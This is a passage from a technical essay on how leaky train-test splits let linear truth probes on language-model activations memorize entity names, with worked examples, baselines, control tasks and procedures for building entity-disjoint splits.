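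Return to the simplified picture of an activation as a sum of separate parts, and suppose the parts do not overlap. Let s be the part for the city and t the part for truth. With n training statements, half of them true, the truth part contributes to all n terms of the sum, each time in the right direction. The city part contributes only to the sibling's term. In the "cities" design it does so in the wrong direction, so leaving the countries aside, the city outweighs the truth when

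|s|² > n × |t|²

With 1,200 training statements, the city part would have to be about 35 times as long as the truth part, so names should do little harm to this probe where the model represents truth clearly. If the model does not represent truth at all, t is zero, and even a short city part can determine the label.

Logistic regression gives more weight to training statements that are hard to fit, so it can rely more on individual names and the threshold can be lower. The general point still holds, because many statements reinforce a common signal of truth and only a few reinforce each name. Memorization affects the score most when the truth signal is weak, as it is for early layers, obscure facts and small training sets.

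This also means that a row-level split can understate a good probe's accuracy. Suppose a probe would be right on 98% of statements about new cities, but a memorized name determines its answer on 5% of the test statements that have siblings in training. The "cities" design makes all of those answers wrong, so accuracy on test statements with siblings in training falls to about 93%. Putting all of a city's statements on the same side of the split could then raise the measured score, although most people would expect a stricter test to lower it.

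### A shuffled model that scored below chance

The downward bias came up in a discussion of Marks's XOR experiments. Marks had put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of the city statements and their negations, and read the activation at the full stop in layer 14. To test whether the XORs depended on anything the model had learned, he made a "reset" version of LLaMA-2-13B by shuffling the numbers within each of its parameters. This destroys the model's knowledge of geography, but it can still distinguish tokens. Probes on the reset model could still tell "Alice" from "Bob", but no longer true statements from false ones.

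A commenter asked how some accuracies could be below 50%, since a probe trained on noise should do no worse than chance. Marks suggested that the probe was learning from names. If most of the training statements containing "India" happened to be true, the probe would learn to call such statements true. But "India" had no association with truth in the full dataset, so most of the remaining statements containing it had to be false, and the probe would mislabel them.

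The commenter restated this with ten statements about India, exactly five of them true, and a random split. If eight of the ten go into training, as in Marks's 80/20 split, there is a 5/9 probability that four of those eight are true and four are false. In that case, a probe that predicts the majority label performs at chance. Otherwise, the training set contains five statements with one label and three with the other. Both test statements then have the label that was less common in training, so the probe gets both wrong. Its expected accuracy is 5/9 × 1/2, or about 28%.

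The bias weakens as a name becomes more common. With 100 statements, 50 of them true, the same probe's expected score would be about 42%. The cities are a more serious problem than the countries, because each city had only four statements in Marks's combined dataset, two true and two false. The expected score there would be about 16% for a probe that followed the majority label for the city, and 10% for one that memorized the pair. The countries were only approximately balanced, because the dataset's builders drew the false countries at random in proportion to their frequency.

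Marks accepted that his training and test sets were not independent and said of such splits, "I see people do this all the time". He then ran the probes on 10,000 inputs built from random text and did not find accuracies far below 50%. This result fits his explanation but does not rule out others, because the new dataset differed from the old one in both size and content. Retraining the probes on the reset model, with each city in either the training set or the test set but not both, would have been a more direct test.

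As another remedy, the commenter proposed drawing the training and test statements independently from the full dataset, with replacement. A probe that memorized cities would then average 50%. However, with the suggested 500 training draws from each set of 1,500, about 28% of the test statements would also appear word for word in training. This would remove the downward bias, but it would also reward a probe that memorized whole statements.

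### A split that separated near-copies

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) measured how much the choice of split can matter. Yen's probe detected whether a passage conflicted with the answer a model would give from memory, not whether a statement was true. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which another name of the same type replaces the correct answer. Each example comes in two versions, one with the conflict and one without, so a row-level split often puts one version in the training set and the other, a near-copy with the opposite label, in the test set.

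Yen trained logistic regressions on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with 3,584 entries. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 with a row-level split and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split. With the second method, the best layer reached about 0.88.

The comparison is good evidence of the mechanism, because the score rose from well below chance to slightly above it when the only change was which unit the split kept together. It does not show that the probe memorized names in particular, since the two versions share a question and nearly all of a passage, and any part of that text could identify the example.

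If layer 8 represented conflict strongly but with the sign reversed, the probe should also get most answers wrong on entities it has never seen. Its accuracy is instead 0.56 on new examples, as expected if siblings caused the 0.244. Flipping the probe's answers would give an accuracy of 0.756 on that test set but only 0.44 on new examples. Genuine reversals do occur, as when early-layer probes trained only on plain statements label negated ones backwards.

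Low scores can also occur without leakage. When Yen applied the conflict probe to a different task, it had an AUC of 0.22 at layer 8 even though its training data had been split by example. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is again 0.5. Random directions in the activation space also produced AUCs that far from chance, so the low score probably resulted from how the task's few cases happened to be positioned in that space, rather than from a sibling.

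### How leakage distorts the choice of layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the highest held-out accuracy. A leaky split can change how the layers rank because they differ in how clearly they represent truth and names. In Marks and Tegmark's visualizations, early layers were uninformative about truth. A probe doesn't need the later layers' processing to identify names, since it can identify words even in the reset model, which has lost everything it learned.

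Consider an early layer where a probe would be 60% accurate on new entities and a middle layer where it would be 85% accurate. Suppose that with a 70/30 split, the early probe follows the sibling's label whenever it has seen the sibling, while the middle probe ignores names. If siblings have the same label, the early probe scores

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

and beats the middle one, so the researcher picks the wrong layer. If siblings have opposite labels, the early probe scores only 0.18. The researcher then picks the right layer but gets an exaggerated picture of how suddenly truth appears between the two. Opposite labels can also lead to a wrong choice if the layer with the clearest truth signal happens to be one where the probe relies more on names.

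Yen concludes that held-out accuracy under a leaky split cannot be used to select a layer. The layer 8 result supports this warning, but the study does not show that leakage led to a worse choice. With the row-level split, Yen selected layer 20 both by held-out accuracy and by a ratio of variances. Layer 20 still averaged 0.88 over 20 splits by example, about the best of any layer.

Layer 20 nevertheless did poorly on the task Yen cared about, which was detecting when a model splitting a biography into separate claims replaced a deliberately altered year with the one it had memorized. The probe's AUC for distinguishing claims with the original year from claims with the altered one was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, even though layer 28 had a lower accuracy on NQ-Swap (0.82). A proper split makes the held-out score reliable for the data it came from, but it doesn't guarantee that the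 same layer is best for a different task.

### Why a truth probe can do better than a word-pair classifier

A linear truth probe does not have to rely on names. Unlike the fixed vectors of a word-pair classifier, an activation can already contain the result of comparing the subject with the object. If the model has stored that result along some direction, the probe can read it with a weighted sum.

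Marks and Tegmark looked for such a result by copying activations from one prompt into another. Both prompts gave examples of statements labelled true or false, then asked for the label of a final statement. This was "The city of Toronto is in Canada" in one prompt and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in the other. They ran the model on the Chicago prompt, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". The activations with a strong effect were at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, and at the end of the statement, including its full stop.

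The full stop is the same token in both prompts, so its activation must have carried information about the words before it. Exchanging the whole activation transfers all of that information. It could be the truth of the statement, as Marks and Tegmark hypothesize, but it could also be the identity of the city, which later layers could still compare with "Canada".

A second experiment separates them better. Marks and Tegmark trained a mass-mean probe on city statements and their negations, then added its direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish words. This had an effect of 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treated the false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements had an effect of 0.97 toward treating them as false. The Spanish statements contain no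 cities, so memorized city labels cannot easily explain these effects.

The directions from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy. Names may partly explain this. When a city appears equally often in true and false training statements, its contribution cancels out of the mass-mean direction, but logistic regression can still use it. Marks and Tegmark instead suggest that logistic regression tilts its boundary to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth.

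The high scores are also weaker evidence of a truth direction than they appear. A mass-mean direction trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same statements, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a linear probe can find something more general than city names, but weaker evidence that it finds truth alone.

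## Testing whether names alone give away the label

A researcher can find most of these problems with little work before trusting a probe's accuracy. The checks below, ordered from least to most work, are counting the labels that each name appears with, training classifiers on names alone, training the probe on the model's input vectors, and training the probe on random labels. Any of these checks can expose a problem, but none can prove that a probe is sound.

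### Counting the labels of each name

The test starts with a list of every subject and object, with the number of true and false statements in which each occurs. In the "cities" dataset, each city appears in one true and one false statement by design, so any imbalance has to come from the countries. Marks and Tegmark limited this imbalance by sampling each false country in proportion to its share of the true statements.

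The simpler method is to draw from all the countries with equal probability, but this causes a problem, as this example shows. Suppose a list has 100 cities, with 40 in China, 20 in India and 5 in each of eight smaller countries. Each city gets one true and one false statement. The table gives the expected counts for both methods, assuming the researcher draws again whenever a city gets its own country.

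| Country | True statements | False, equal probabilities | Share true | False, matched probabilities | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 40 | 6.7 | 86% | 26.8 | 60% |
| India | 20 | 8.9 | 69% | 21.8 | 48% |
| Each smaller country | 5 | 10.6 | 32% | 6.4 | 44% |

With equal probabilities, a classifier that knows only the country can be right 72% of the time by calling every statement about China or India true and all the others false. Matching the probabilities reduces the best score possible from the country alone to 57%. Some imbalance remains because no Chinese city can have China as its false country, and this has a larger effect when one country dominates the list.

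Shuffling the countries removes the imbalance. The researcher rearranges the list of true countries so that no city keeps its own country, which is possible if no country has more than half the cities. Each country then appears in exactly as many false statements as true ones, like the hypernyms in the Baroni word pairs.

The number of times each name appears in true and false statements needs to be counted separately for subjects and objects. Marks and Tegmark's "larger_than" dataset contains all 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" for 45 number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Each number word occurs equally often in true and false statements, so a count that ignores position shows no imbalance. But every statement that begins with "ninety-nine" is true, and every statement that begins with "fifty-one" is false. The first number alone is enough to label 76% of the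 statements correctly.

A researcher can reduce the counts to one figure by labeling each statement with its name's more common label and computing the accuracy. Rare names inflate this figure. If every name had two statements with random labels, the average would be 75%. The researcher should therefore shuffle the labels many times and compare the real figure with the shuffled ones. A higher real figure means that names predict labels. A lower one is also a warning, because balancing the labels within each name can push a memorizing probe below chance on a row-level split. This happens in the "cities" dataset, where each city has both labels equally often and the figure is exactly 50%.

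Lopsided label counts are harmless if each name occurs only once. In Marks and Tegmark's set of Spanish translations, half of the Spanish words are paired with their correct meaning and half with a wrong one. Each Spanish word occurs in only one statement, so it has only one label, but a test statement cannot repeat a Spanish word from training. If a researcher adds the negated statements, each Spanish word gets a second statement with the opposite label, and a test statement can then repeat a Spanish word from training.

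Counting does not detect properties that many names share. If the true statements were mostly about large cities and the false ones about small towns, a probe could use that difference even if no name occurred twice.

### Classifiers that see only names

The next step is to train a classifier without the language model, as Levy and colleagues did with one-hot vectors. It should be the same kind of classifier as the truth probe and use the same split. Useful inputs are the object alone, the subject alone, both with their slots marked, and a bag of words, which records the words in a statement but not their order.

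If the labels are balanced and names carry no information about them, each of these baselines should be about 50% accurate. With 450 test statements, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a result more than 5 points above or below 50% needs an explanation. For example, a subject-only classifier should score about 15% on "cities" with a 70/30 row-level split, and a researcher who only looks for high baselines would miss the problem.

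The "larger_than" statements about numbers show why it is worth trying several inputs. A bag of words can get at most half of the full set right, because "x is larger than y" and "y is larger than x" contain the same words but have opposite labels. A linear classifier that receives both names, each marked as subject or object, can get every statement right by giving each number a weight equal to its value as the subject and minus that value as the object. Additive classifiers can learn an ordering like this, though they cannot learn to match cats with animals and chairs with furniture. High accuracy on held-out "larger_than" statements is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects a comparison made by the language model.

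Baselines of this kind have revealed serious problems in datasets used for safety work. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) examined 26 public datasets covering subjects such as harmful requests, jailbreaks and toxic comments. They gave a classifier only the single words and two-word phrases in each text, and kept texts that shared a key, such as a conversation or template, on the same side of the train-test split. They could score 14 of the datasets this way, and the AUC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all of them. They had excluded another dataset, of sycophancy questions written from a single template, because 53.6% of its labels leaked between training and test data.

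Wu and Wei used the same 14 datasets to train a probe that reads every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. With only 32 labels, the probe reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on seven of them. It may not have relied on individual words, but its scores on those seven datasets are not evidence that it used anything else. This is less of a problem for detecting harm than it would be for detecting truth, because a word such as "counterfeit" is real evidence that a request is harmful.

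Wu and Wei's own truth dataset tests the probe on relations absent from its training data, but it still contains a spelling cue. A classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUC of 0.85 on the relation "given name" and 0.61 on "subclass of". For example, one true statement is that the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi, and its false counterpart gives the name as Angelo. Wu and Wei had removed facts whose subject and object share a word, but this one passed the filter because "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi" differ by an apostrophe. They kept both relations in the test set, so separate scores for them would be useful.

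A one-hot baseline would not detect this cue, because "Gen'ichi" may never have occurred in training. Another baseline that receives only the number of letter sequences the subject and object share can test for it.

Names-only baselines also do not detect memorization of subject-object pairs. If the dataset contains paraphrases, the researcher should add a one-hot vector for the pair to the baseline's inputs. Even then, 50% baseline accuracy does not rule out memorization by the probe, because activations combine words in ways that these inputs do not.

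### The same probe on the input vectors

Layer 0 of a language model consists of the vectors it looks up for the tokens, before any layer has combined them. A probe trained on these vectors can use the names in a statement but nothing the model computes from the statement as a whole. If this probe scores nearly as well as the probe at the best layer, the best layer's score is poor evidence that the model computes whether statements are true.

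The choice of token can make this check meaningless. Researchers often apply truth probes to the closing full stop, but in models such as LLaMA the full stop has the same layer-0 vector in every statement, so the probe would score exactly at chance and appear to pass. A better input is the average vector of the subject's tokens concatenated with the average vector of the object's tokens. A linear probe on this input adds separate scores for the subject and object, as the old word-pair classifiers did, so it cannot detect whether a city and a country match.

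Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give an idea of how much information the input vectors can contain. For each relation, such as a person's birthplace, they trained a linear map rather than a truth probe. The map goes from the subject's activation to the vector that the model uses to output the first token of the answer. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the map's prediction. No subject occurred in both the training and the test data. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over five language models. A right answer scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

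| Subjects | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 0 as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 64% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 68% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 66% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 83% |

For most categories, the map reached about two thirds of the best score at layer 0, although the test subjects were not in its training data. Some of that score requires no information about the subject, since a map that always gives the most common religion or language will often be right. The rest probably comes from the names. A surname can suggest a birthplace, and a company's name can suggest its industry. Removing shared entities from a truth dataset would leave such clues in place.

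The input vectors can also contain facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer model on the same kind of data and found the answers easier to read at layer 0 than after the layer. The right token ranked first 71% of the time at layer 0 and 52% after the layer, because training had stored the facts in the names' own vectors. A high score at layer 0 can therefore come from a name's identity or from what the model has stored about it. Replacing each token's vector with random numbers, as Weeds and colleagues did for word pairs, leaves only the identity.

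A low score at layer 0 is some evidence against memorization, but it doesn't rule it out at later layers. Names can still be decoded there, and a vector specific to a pair of names can form only after the model has combined them. A probe at layer 15 could therefore memorize pairs that no probe at layer 0 could detect.

### Random labels that stay with the name

The checks so far concern the data and the activations. A control task tests how easily the probe itself can memorize. Hewitt and Liang designed it for part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which uses the same method, divides the construction into two steps:

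1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever its role in the sentence.

The researcher trains the same probe on these labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that occurred in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest.

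Hewitt and Liang used 45 tags and read the activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The last two rows of the table show their results for probes of restricted size.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
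| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All five probes score about the same on the real tags, but the larger neural networks could memorize arbitrary tags almost as well. Their 0.1-point gain over the linear probe may come from this ability to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer made memorization harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

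The control task can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain the higher accuracy there.

### Random labels for cities and pairs

A control task for a truth probe must assign random labels by entity. The researcher tosses a coin for each city and gives the result to every statement about that city. If every statement got its own coin toss, held-out accuracy would be about 50% for any probe, including one that had memorized every city. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, leaves out this detail and describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs.

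The "cities" design has two statements per city and a 70/30 row-level split. In the control, where a coin toss sets each city's label, a probe that memorizes cities perfectly would score 85%, and one that cannot apply a city's label to another statement would score 50%. Testing for pair memorization requires a coin toss per pair instead, and a dataset with paraphrases, so that pairs recur. Both controls require a row-level split, because on an entity-disjoint split the control accuracy is 50% by construction, whatever the probe has memorized.

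Selectivity is harder to interpret here than it was for grammar. Suppose a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 80% on the control, for a selectivity of 17 points. This does not show that memorization supplied any of the other 80 points of the 97%, because remembering cities would have lowered the score on the real data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly objects that control tasks in general can be trivial. They give every word a single fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of real language and lets a lookup table solve the task. The city control has the same defect, because its cities no longer have one statement of each kind.

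To fix this, the researcher tosses a coin for each city and swaps the labels of its two statements on heads. Every city still has one "true" and one "false", but the labels are now unrelated to truth. A probe that perfectly memorizes cities now scores 15%, and a probe unaffected by names still scores 50%. A probe's shortfall from 50% estimates how much names can shift the score in this dataset when no truth signal competes with them.

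*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially for all three of the paper's methods when a randomly initialized language model replaced the trained one. It therefore also depends on how clearly the activations identify words. This makes control accuracy a flawed measure of a probe's capacity in isolation, but useful for testing whether a particular probe can memorize names from a particular layer. A good result at one layer cannot be assumed to hold at another.

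A control task does not show that the probe trained on real labels memorized names. That probe may learn a strong truth signal first, after which the names add little.

### Measuring how much the probe had to learn

Accuracy does not measure how many examples a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice has to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for a coin-flip guess, 0.15 bits for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence, and 3.3 bits for a wrong one made with the same confidence.

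Bob does not start with a trained probe, so its cost has to enter the total. The method that is easier to implement, online coding, works like this:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels at the full price, which is 1 bit each for true-or-false labels.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

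The total code length is short if the probe predicts well after training on few examples. Voita and Titov compared real and random part-of-speech tags, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
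| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, so selectivity is negative, but the description length is still shorter for the real tags. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to encode. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave a similar ratio. Voita and Titov also found that description length changed little with the probe's size, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes to make them selective.

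The same reasoning applies to 750 cities with two statements each, if Alice and Bob retrain after every label. With one random label per city, a perfect lookup table uses 1 bit for the first statement about each city and almost none for the second, about 750 bits in total. If the probe can learn a truth signal from 100 statements, the labels take little more than 100 bits. With the real labels, the lookup table predicts the wrong label with high confidence for the second statement about each city, and can use more than the 1,500 bits needed for plain guessing.

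The result depends on the order of the statements, so a small dataset needs an average over several random orders. A short description also does not identify what the probe learned, because a spelling cue that works for every name is as easy to learn as truth.

### Choosing a check for a particular suspicion

The object-only baseline and the control task can give different results without contradicting each other. If the baseline scores 50% and control accuracy is near its ceiling, the probe could memorize countries, but this would not help it predict the balanced labels. The split then needs attention. If the baseline is high and control accuracy is low, the labels need attention, because a few frequent names probably predict them and even a weak probe could learn that association.

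| Suspicion | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Some names occur mostly with one label | Label counts for each slot | More predictable than with shuffled labels |
| Memorized names are lowering the score | Subject-only baseline on the probe's own split | Accuracy well below 50% |
| The wording reveals the label | Object-only, bag-of-words and shared-letter baselines | Accuracy above about 55% |
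| The model's later layers add little to the names | Same probe on layer-0 vectors of the names | Score close to the best layer's |
| The probe can store a label for each name | Control task with one random label per entity | Accuracy near the memorizer's ceiling |
| The probe learns name by name instead of finding a general rule | Description length | Real labels cost about as many bits as random ones |

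## Building a split that keeps entities apart

Every split has a unit that it never divides between training and test data. In a row-level split, this unit is a single statement. Larger units leave a probe less to reuse from memory, but they can require discarding data, and they leave fewer independent test cases. With city statements, the discarded data are false statements that pair a training city with a test country. Researchers can avoid this loss by choosing the false countries after the split.

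### Six possible holding units

The table compares six choices of which unit to hold out from a dataset of 1,000 cities, each with one true and one false statement. About 70% of the data goes to training. The last column gives the expected accuracy of a probe that memorizes only each city's training label and guesses on new cities.

| Holding unit | What the probe can no longer reuse | What it can still reuse | Statements lost | Expected accuracy from memorized cities |
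|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The exact statement | Pairs in other wordings, cities, countries | None | 0.15 |
| Subject-object pair | The pair in any wording | Cities, countries | None | 0.15 |
| Subject (city) | Cities | Countries | None | 0.50 |
| Object (country) | Countries | Cities | None | 0.15 |
| Both entities | Cities and countries | The relation and its wording | None to 840, depending on the method | 0.50 |
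| Relation | The relation and its wording | Any entity | None, but the dataset needs many relations | Does not apply to one relation |

A pair-disjoint split differs from a row-level one only if pairs recur, which they don't in a dataset with one wording. In a dataset with paraphrases, it removes the advantage of memorizing pairs without discarding any data. It does not remove the bias from city names, because Riga can appear with Latvia in the training data and with Estonia in the test data.

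A subject-disjoint split puts both statements about a city in the training set or both in the test set. This also has no drawbacks, and it is enough to bring a probe that memorizes cities back up to 50% accuracy. Countries that appear in both sets do little harm if their labels are balanced. In the word-pair dataset BLESS, the second words had unbalanced labels, so separating only the first words would have left most of the memorization problem.

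An object-disjoint split can still put the same city on both sides. Suppose each country is assigned to one side, along with every statement that mentions it. This keeps all 2,000 statements and leaves the labels balanced on both sides. But a city's true and false statements mention different countries, so they can end up on opposite sides, and a probe that memorizes cities scores 0.15, as on a row-level split.

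Only an entity-disjoint split removes both kinds of name. A relation-disjoint split tests whether what the probe learned from statements about locations also works for statements about, say, marriages, but it does not control which names recur. A researcher who wants to claim that a probe works for any fact about any entity needs to separate both entities and relations.

Researchers can split by both subject and relation by first assigning each subject to the training or test side and then holding out some relations for testing. If 70% of the subjects are on the training side, the training data keeps 70% of the statements with training relations, and the test data keeps 30% of the statements with held-out relations. The remaining statements are discarded, which is easily tolerable in a dataset of a million statements but not in one of 1,500.

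### How false statements join everything together

A general way to find an entity-disjoint split is to treat the dataset as a network in which each entity is a node and each statement is an edge between its subject and its object. The researcher starts with every entity in its own group, then merges the groups of the two entities in each statement. Because no statement then connects two groups, assigning each whole group to either training or test keeps any entity from appearing in both, without losing a statement.

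This works well if the network contains only true statements. Each country then forms a group with its own cities, such as Latvia with Riga and other Latvian cities, so there are about as many groups as countries.

The network must also include the false statements, which link the country groups together. For example, "The city of Riga is in Estonia" merges the Latvian group with the Estonian one. If the 1,000 cities belong to 100 countries and each false country is drawn at random from the whole list, the false statements add 1,000 random links between countries. About 200 such links would be enough to join about 98 of the 100 countries into one group, and 1,000 will almost certainly join them all, leaving a single group that cannot be split.

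Leaving the false statements out of the network does not keep the entities apart. If Riga and Latvia are in the training set and Estonia is in the test set, the false statement that Riga is in Estonia names an entity from each set, so it creates an overlap whichever set it is placed in.

### Splitting 1,000 cities

Suppose each of the 100 countries has ten cities. The researcher randomly assigns 70 countries to training and 30 to testing, and puts each city in the same set as its country. Each of the 1,000 true statements then has both its entities in the same set, which gives 700 statements for training and 300 for testing.

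A false statement survives only if its randomly chosen country is on the same side as the city. The probability is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

so about 580 of the 1,000 false statements survive. The other 420 are mixed, with one entity on each side. The table compares three ways of dealing with them.

| Method | Training: true, false | Test: true, false | Statements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the mixed statements | 700, 490 | 300, 90 | 420 |
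| Drop them and the true statements about the same cities | 490, 490 | 90, 90 | 840 |
| Draw the false countries within each side | 700, 700 | 300, 300 | 0 |

Dropping only the mixed statements unbalances the classes, especially on the smaller side of the split. The test set is now 77% true, so a probe that always predicts "true" would be 77% accurate. Reporting AUC would remove that advantage, but an estimate based on 90 false statements would still be imprecise. Dropping the matching true statements as well restores the balance but reduces the test set from 600 statements to 180.

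Setting aside calibration data as well removes more statements. If the countries are split 55/20/25 between training, calibration and test data, only about 405 of the 1,000 false statements remain (0.55² + 0.20² + 0.25² = 0.405).

Drawing the false countries within each side avoids all of these problems. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the true city-country pairs and merge entries that refer to the same entity or share a name.
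2. Group the cities and countries by following the true pairs.
3. Assign whole groups to training or test at random, placing very large ones first.
4. On each side, shuffle the countries among the cities so that no city gets its own country.
5. Write the true and false statements, with any negations and paraphrases, from the resulting pairs.
6. List the entities on each side and check that no entity is on both lists.

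Real countries differ greatly in size, which complicates the third and fourth steps. Suppose China has 20% of the cities and the test side holds 30%. If China were on the test side, two thirds of the test cities would be Chinese, and no shuffle could assign every one of them a country other than China. China therefore has to be on the training side. The test set is then less representative because it never contains the largest country. The model may also know less about the smaller countries, so a low score could reflect missing knowledge rather than a probe that memorizes.

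The other countries should be assigned at random rather than by region. If the test countries were all in West Africa, the wrong country in each false statement would be close to the right one, so the false statements would probably be harder to recognize than in training.

If a researcher cannot draw the false statements again, for example because people wrote them by hand, the only option is to drop the mixed statements and rebalance. Trying many random assignments and keeping the one with the fewest mixed statements may help if the false statements mostly join neighbouring countries, but will help little if they join countries at random.

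### Aliases, shared names and shared parts of names

The procedure compares entities by name, but one entity can have several names. If "Burma" is in the training data and "Myanmar" is in the test data, a simple comparison misses the overlap. The language model may represent the two names similarly, so a probe could reuse what it learned from one for the other. Researchers can merge such entries using GeoNames, a geographical database that lists alternative names for each place. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used these alternative names to check that the places they invented did not exist. The same problem arises with drugs, which can have both brand names and chemical names.

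Different entities can also share a name. When a city name occurs in several countries, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included a true pair for each country, whereas Marks and Tegmark left such cities out. A probe reads activations produced by the name, so the split should treat cities with the same name as one node, which joins their countries into one group. If there are only a few such names, leaving them out is simpler.

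Parts of names are harder to handle because language models split names into pieces. It is sensible to merge names that share a distinctive part, such as "Guinea", "Guinea-Bissau" and "Equatorial Guinea", or "angina" and "unstable angina". But merging all names that share any word would join every city with "San" or "New" in its name, and soon most of the list. A reasonable compromise is to merge only names that share a rare word. Training a bag-of-words classifier on the new split can then show how much the common words predict.

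No split removes word overlap within a statement. For example, the dataset of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad includes Guatemala City, and the true statement about this city has "Guatemala" in both the city slot and the country slot. A probe could learn that a repeated name means "true" and apply this to cities and countries it has never seen.

Entities also have to be compared across slots. In a dictionary dataset, a noun can be the subject of one statement and the synonym or category in another. The list of training entities should therefore include the nouns from both slots of the training statements, and the list of test entities should do the same for the test statements.

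An entity-disjoint split automatically keeps negations and paraphrases with the original statement, since they contain the same names. In a pair-disjoint split, the researcher has to identify the pair behind each wording and keep all of its wordings together. Compound statements need more care because they contain more entities. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studied how well a model's belief in one statement holds up when another is taken as given. It used inputs of the form "Given x, P", where x and P were statements already assigned to the same part of the data, so combining them did not carry entities from one part to another.

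### A published split that keeps pairs apart

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets and divided each into training, calibration and test data (about 55/20/25). They put each subject-object pair in only one of the three parts, so a statement and its negation are always in the same part.

| Dataset | Source | Training | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | GeoNames | 3,999 | 1,398 | 1,855 |
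| Medical Indications | DrugBank, a database of drugs | 3,849 | 1,327 | 1,727 |
| Word Definitions | WordsAPI, an online dictionary | 4,717 | 1,628 | 2,155 |

The city dataset uses 1,400 city names, half of them the most populous and half a random sample of the rest. It pairs cities with wrong countries and includes each pair with both "is" and "is not". In the medical dataset, a drug's false disease shares no words with its true diseases, so a statement labeled false is less likely to be true. The dictionary dataset has three templates, one each for instances, types and synonyms.

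The pair rule alone allows a city to appear in two parts of the split. If the pairs were assigned at random, about 55% of the test statements about real cities would mention a city whose other pair is in training.

The negations reduce this harm. When the training data contains both "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia", one statement is true and the other false, so the city's name alone does not predict the label. A probe could still learn that statements about Riga are true when they contain "is" and false when they contain "is not". It would then mislabel both test statements about Riga and Estonia. Marks's experiments on combinations of features suggest that a linear probe can read such a combination from the activations, though less easily than the city's name.

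The invented places raise a different problem because every statement about the invented cities has the label "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated the place names with a program that imitates the letter sequences of real names, then removed any that turned out to exist, which left 219 cities and 138 countries. The dataset has 876 plain statements about these cities, an average of four per city, and as many negated ones.

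The label therefore depends only on the entity, so memorizing entities can raise a probe's score. If each city occurs with four different countries and the pairs are assigned at random, a test statement's city has a 91% chance of also occurring in training (1 − 0.45³ = 0.91), always with the same label. A probe could recognize "Staakess" from training without detecting that the model has no information about it. Unfamiliar names may also produce distinctive activations that the probe can use, but this split cannot separate the two explanations. Putting all statements about each invented city in the same part of the data would largely separate them.

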